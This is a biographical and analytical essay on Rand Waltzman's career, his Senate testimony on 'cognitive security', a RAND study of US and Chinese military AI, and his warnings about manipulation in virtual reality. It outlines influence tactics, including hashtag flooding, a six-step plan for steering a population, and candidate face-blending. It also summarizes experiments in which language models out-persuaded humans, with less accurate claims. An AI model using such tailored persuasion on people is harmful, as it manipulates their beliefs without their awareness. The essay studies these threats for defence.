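After DARPA, Waltzman went to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department funds to work on software and computer security. The Org lists him as the institute's associate director of research from June 2015 to August 2016, then as its chief technology officer in Washington from September to December 2016. The Potomac Institute describes the second post as an acting one. In January 2017 he joined RAND as a senior information scientist, and he later also became its deputy chief technology officer. The biographies don't date that promotion, but he held the title by September 2020, when he was the guest on the first episode of the Information Professionals Association's podcast, *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security* (2020).

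The sources disagree about when he left RAND. The Org lists his job there as ending in December 2020, and the Potomac Institute calls him a former deputy chief technology officer. The undated NATO Engages biography lists that post as current. A newspaper byline from August 2022 calls him an adjunct at RAND, as does the Information Professionals Association's *#208 Rand Waltzman on Disinformation 101* (2024). These descriptions would be consistent if he left his staff job around the end of 2020 and stayed on as an adjunct, and if the NATO Engages page is older than the others.

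Waltzman is also on the Potomac Institute's board of regents and was a founding board member of the Information Professionals Association, a nonprofit for people who work on influence and national security. The association's *#100 Rand Waltzman on the Metaverse and Immersive Virtual Reality*, from June 2022, lists him as an advisory board member of HADES, an initiative of the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC. The Org is the only source for his role as a public sector adviser to Zignal Labs, a company that sells software for analyzing online discussion. His latest known position is given in his May 2025 essay, *Emerging Cognitive Threats* (Waltzman, 2025). The byline still calls him a RAND adjunct, while the note at the end says he is "now retired - sort of".

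### Protecting people as well as computers

On April 27, 2017, a few months after joining RAND, Waltzman testified before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that wanted to learn from Russia's interference in the 2016 election. In his testimony, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber Enabled Information Operations* (2019), he argued that cybersecurity defends computers and networks, but that these can work perfectly while someone uses them to manipulate a whole population. He called the missing defense against such manipulation "cognitive security".

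He explained the difference with two attacks. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. The other attack took place in Moscow in December 2011, when opponents of the government planned a demonstration in Triumfalnaya Square. They tagged tweets containing instructions with #Triumfalnaya so that supporters could find them. Government sympathizers then used software to post ten junk tweets a second with the same hashtag.

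Twitter's servers could easily handle ten extra tweets a second, but the protesters couldn't read that fast. If a protester looked away for one minute while the organizers posted a single instruction, she would come back to 600 junk tweets. At one second per tweet, she might need ten minutes to find the instruction, and by then another 6,000 would have arrived. According to Waltzman, Twitter didn't intervene because the flood broke none of its rules.

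He exaggerated when he told the senators that the flood had "destroyed the operation". Protesters gathered in the square that December, and much larger crowds demonstrated elsewhere in Moscow a few days later. The case still supports his distinction, because the attack targeted readers' attention and did not damage the computers.

His written testimony cited an attack in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. US shares lost about $136 billion and recovered it within about five minutes. This is a weaker example of the need for a new field, because better security on the account could have prevented it. Waltzman acknowledged that the attack was partly technical.

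A case from India that September involved no hacking. Someone posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption that called the victims Hindus and the mob Muslims. The killings had not taken place in India, but it took 13,000 troops to stop the violence that followed. Waltzman attributed the success of both deceptions to what he called a cognitive vulnerability, meaning that the audience was ready to believe the claim because it fitted an existing fear.

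Computer security specialists already studied deception, usually under the name of social engineering. The testimony distinguishes cognitive security from that work in three ways:

- It deals with large groups, while social engineering usually targets a few people.
- The attacker wants to change what people believe or do. In a phishing attack, by contrast, deceiving an employee is only a way to get into a computer.
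- It relies on formal methods and measurement, where accounts of social engineering are mostly descriptive.

The Information Professionals Association credits Waltzman with coining the term "cognitive security". He helped found the association, so this is nearly his own account. On its podcast, he compared the threat to a chronic disease that people can manage but not cure.

### A center and a study

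Waltzman asked the Senate for two things. The first was a nonprofit, nonpartisan, nongovernmental center for cognitive security. It would bring together psychologists, computer scientists, marketers, political campaigners and others to set research goals, turn existing results into usable tools and train people.

His idea for a center dated from September 2015, when he was at the Software Engineering Institute. He argued for it in an article now available from the Information Professionals Association as *Weaponization of the Information Environment*, and in a separate proposal written that month, which his testimony quotes at length. In the article he presented the center as a way to use SMISC, his DARPA program on social media. His "biggest fear" was that, because of legal limits, America's adversaries would benefit most from the program's research.

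By 2017 he had worked out more of the details. In his spoken statement he said the center "would not be operational", but in the written version he gave it a response team to identify influence campaigns and send out warnings. He also wanted the US government to pay all the center's costs for the first five years, though he warned that this could make it look like an arm of the government. As an alternative he suggested money from private foundations and international bodies such as the United Nations.

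Second, he asked for a study of the law by an organization like the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. The study would examine which laws and policies made information operations "difficult to impossible", how to update them, and what kind of organization should manage cognitive security. In the first question, Waltzman assumed that the restrictions were a problem, as he had thought for years. In his 2018 interview with Magee, he complained that public social media data was open to "everybody except the United States government".

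Waltzman opened his testimony with a story that suggests the law was only part of the problem. In March 2006, US special forces in Iraq killed 16 or 17 members of the Jaish al-Mahdi militia and freed a hostage. Within an hour, surviving fighters had laid the bodies on prayer mats and published photographs as evidence that the Americans had murdered unarmed men at prayer. The soldiers had filmed the whole operation and could disprove this, but the Army took three days to respond. It then kept the unit out of action for a month while it investigated. The Army already had the evidence it needed, so a faster way of approving its release might have been enough, without any new technology.

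Two other witnesses proposed different remedies. Michael Lumpkin had led the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that President Obama set up in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda. Congress had just extended its mission to include propaganda by foreign states. Lumpkin said the office was too junior to direct other agencies and could only make suggestions. Its budget had grown from $5.6 million in fiscal year 2015 but was still under $40 million in 2017. He wanted to give it a role like that of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies.

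The two plans were compatible. Lumpkin wanted one office with the power to run the government's response, while Waltzman wanted an outside institution to supply research, tools and warnings. Lumpkin's office would have lacked the public trust that independence can bring, and Waltzman's center could not have made anyone act on its warnings.

Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute objected to relying on technology. He called social media analysis packages "digital snake oil" and said they had missed both the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's interference in 2016. He and his colleagues had tracked the Russian campaign with home computers and a credit card. Watts would have started with skilled analysts and let them build or rent the tools they needed. Waltzman's plan depended heavily on technology, including "information maps", software that would track who was passing messages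 to whom and help plan a response.

### The end of the Global Engagement Center

Neither plan succeeded. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's legal authority lapse in December 2024. The State Department moved some of the center's work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025, saying it had silenced and censored Americans.

There is no sign that the government funded Waltzman's center, but his term "cognitive security" has spread. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, lists it as a mission area in *Cognitive Security*. *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, by Yin and Heng at Stanford, defines it as protection against hazardous influence on perception, reasoning and judgment. Yin and Heng direct a task force with a purpose close to Waltzman's, but neither it nor ARLIS amounts to the national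 center he proposed.

The free-speech objection to such work covers indirect as well as direct censorship. The Global Engagement Center had funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated news sites so that advertisers could avoid those it considered risky. In 2023, Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department. They argued that the government was paying others to suppress lawful speech it disliked, which the Constitution forbids it to do itself. The department's defenders answered that its money had supported work on foreign media.

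Waltzman's center would have faced the same objection. A private body that depends on federal money and issues warnings about influence campaigns will sometimes flag posts by Americans who sincerely hold the view that a foreign government is promoting. If platforms then remove those posts, the center's nonprofit status does little to help the people who wrote them. In his testimony, Waltzman treated government funding as a threat to the center's credibility but didn't discuss its effect on speech. But the center would have had no power to remove anything, and a public warning adds information for readers to judge. His alternative of private and international funding would also have considerably weakened the constitutional argument against it.

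### The forecast of automated persuasion

The testimony also contains a forecast about AI. Waltzman described how an attacker might work on a population:

1. Divide it into communities by interests, politics or worries.
2. Find the people in each community who are most susceptible to a given type of message.
3. Work out how ideas travel within the community.
4. Identify the stories that dominate its conversation.
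5. Design a story that can displace an unfavorable one, and spread it.
6. Watch the response and adjust in real time.

He said technology could already support every step on a large scale, but people still had to apply the psychology by hand. He called automating that part "the next stage in technology development". He also announced an "age of mass customization" in persuasion, with messages tailored to their audiences.

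Language models soon made the forecast look plausible. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, examined how such models could change who runs influence campaigns and what methods they use. Two large experiments published in 2025 tested how well language models persuade people.

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as a human. This strongly supports Waltzman on both points, since the model wrote and tailored its arguments without help.

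*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The results support the forecast of automation but weaken the forecast of customization. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective approach was to supply a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

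Both experiments mainly test the fifth step on Waltzman's list. They also test part of the sixth, because a chatbot adjusts its argument as the conversation goes on. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention. A real campaign first has to find its audience and get noticed, which is the purpose of the first four steps, and these experiments don't measure how well AI can do that.

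### American and Chinese military AI

Waltzman's main RAND publication on AI itself concerned military competition between the United States and China. *Maintaining the Competitive Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, on which he was the first of nine authors, compared the two countries' strategies, cultures and military development, using sources in English and Chinese. The US Air Force commissioned the study, and RAND presented it to the military in early 2019 but did not publish it until 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *US has ‘modest’ lead over China in artificial intelligence*.

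They doubted that anyone could say definitively which country led in AI overall. As of early 2020, they thought the United States had a modest lead in the technology because of its strength in advanced semiconductors, which China was spending heavily to match. China had more data, partly because its privacy laws did little to restrict collection, but they thought this probably wasn't enough to offset the American advantage in chips.

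Their more unusual conclusion was that neither basic research nor commercial industry should matter much in a comparison of the two militaries. They reasoned that research is available to everyone and that companies sell wherever there is a market. They thought the comparison should depend on how well the Pentagon could turn AI into working military systems, test them, and develop ways of fighting with them, all of which were under its own control.

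The argument depends on research staying open and trade staying free, and both conditions have weakened since. The leading AI companies now publish few details of how they train their best models, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The advice about engineering and testing doesn't depend on those conditions, because a military can't safely use a system it can't test, whoever invented it.

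In an interview about the study for Medill's *China thinks it has found a way to surpass the U.S. military* (2020), Waltzman said that the US military mostly reacted to new AI research instead of developing AI itself. He suggested a "Manhattan Project-like" effort. This was consistent with the study, which played down basic research and recommended that the Pentagon concentrate on engineering, because the wartime atomic bomb project was largely a feat of engineering.

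### Manipulation in virtual reality

Waltzman later returned to the subject of influence, this time in virtual reality. In the Washington Post article *Facebook misinformation is bad enough. The metaverse will be worse*, Waltzman (2022) imagined a candidate addressing millions of people in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that Meta and other companies were building. Each viewer would see the candidate's face subtly blended with their own, and would like the candidate more without knowing why.

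He based this on experiments at Stanford University, in which researchers blended photographs of candidates and participants. Participants didn't notice even when 40% of the features were their own, and they rated the candidate more favorably. In his 2025 essay he added that voting had shifted by 20% in one experiment.

The experiments support a narrower claim than his scenario requires. In the 2022 article he described the politician in the photographs as "unfamiliar", but he dropped that qualification in 2025. The omission matters because a candidate who can draw an audience of millions is usually well known. When the Stanford researchers used George W. Bush and John Kerry shortly before the 2004 election, the blending influenced independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans.

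Waltzman thought virtual reality would be more powerful than social media for two reasons. Users feel that they are meeting one another directly, which he called presence, and they feel that their virtual body is their own, which he called embodiment. In 2025 he also warned that a headset that tracks eye movements, facial muscles and skin response could estimate a user's emotions from moment to moment. Software could then change what the user sees, measure the reaction and change it again. He described a scenario in which an enemy breaks into a virtual meeting place for soldiers and plants a conversation between two fake comrades to spread panic.

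He proposed starting with a catalog of emotional manipulation techniques, drawn from psychology and from therapists who already use virtual reality to treat phobias. In 2022 he also suggested an artificial character that would wander through virtual worlds and raise an alarm when someone tried to manipulate it.

In 2022 he wrote that his scenario could happen "soon", but in 2025 he estimated that the full range of virtual body language was still two to five years away. By then, language models had come much closer than virtual reality to the automated persuasion he had forecast to the Senate, using only text, but neither piece discusses them.
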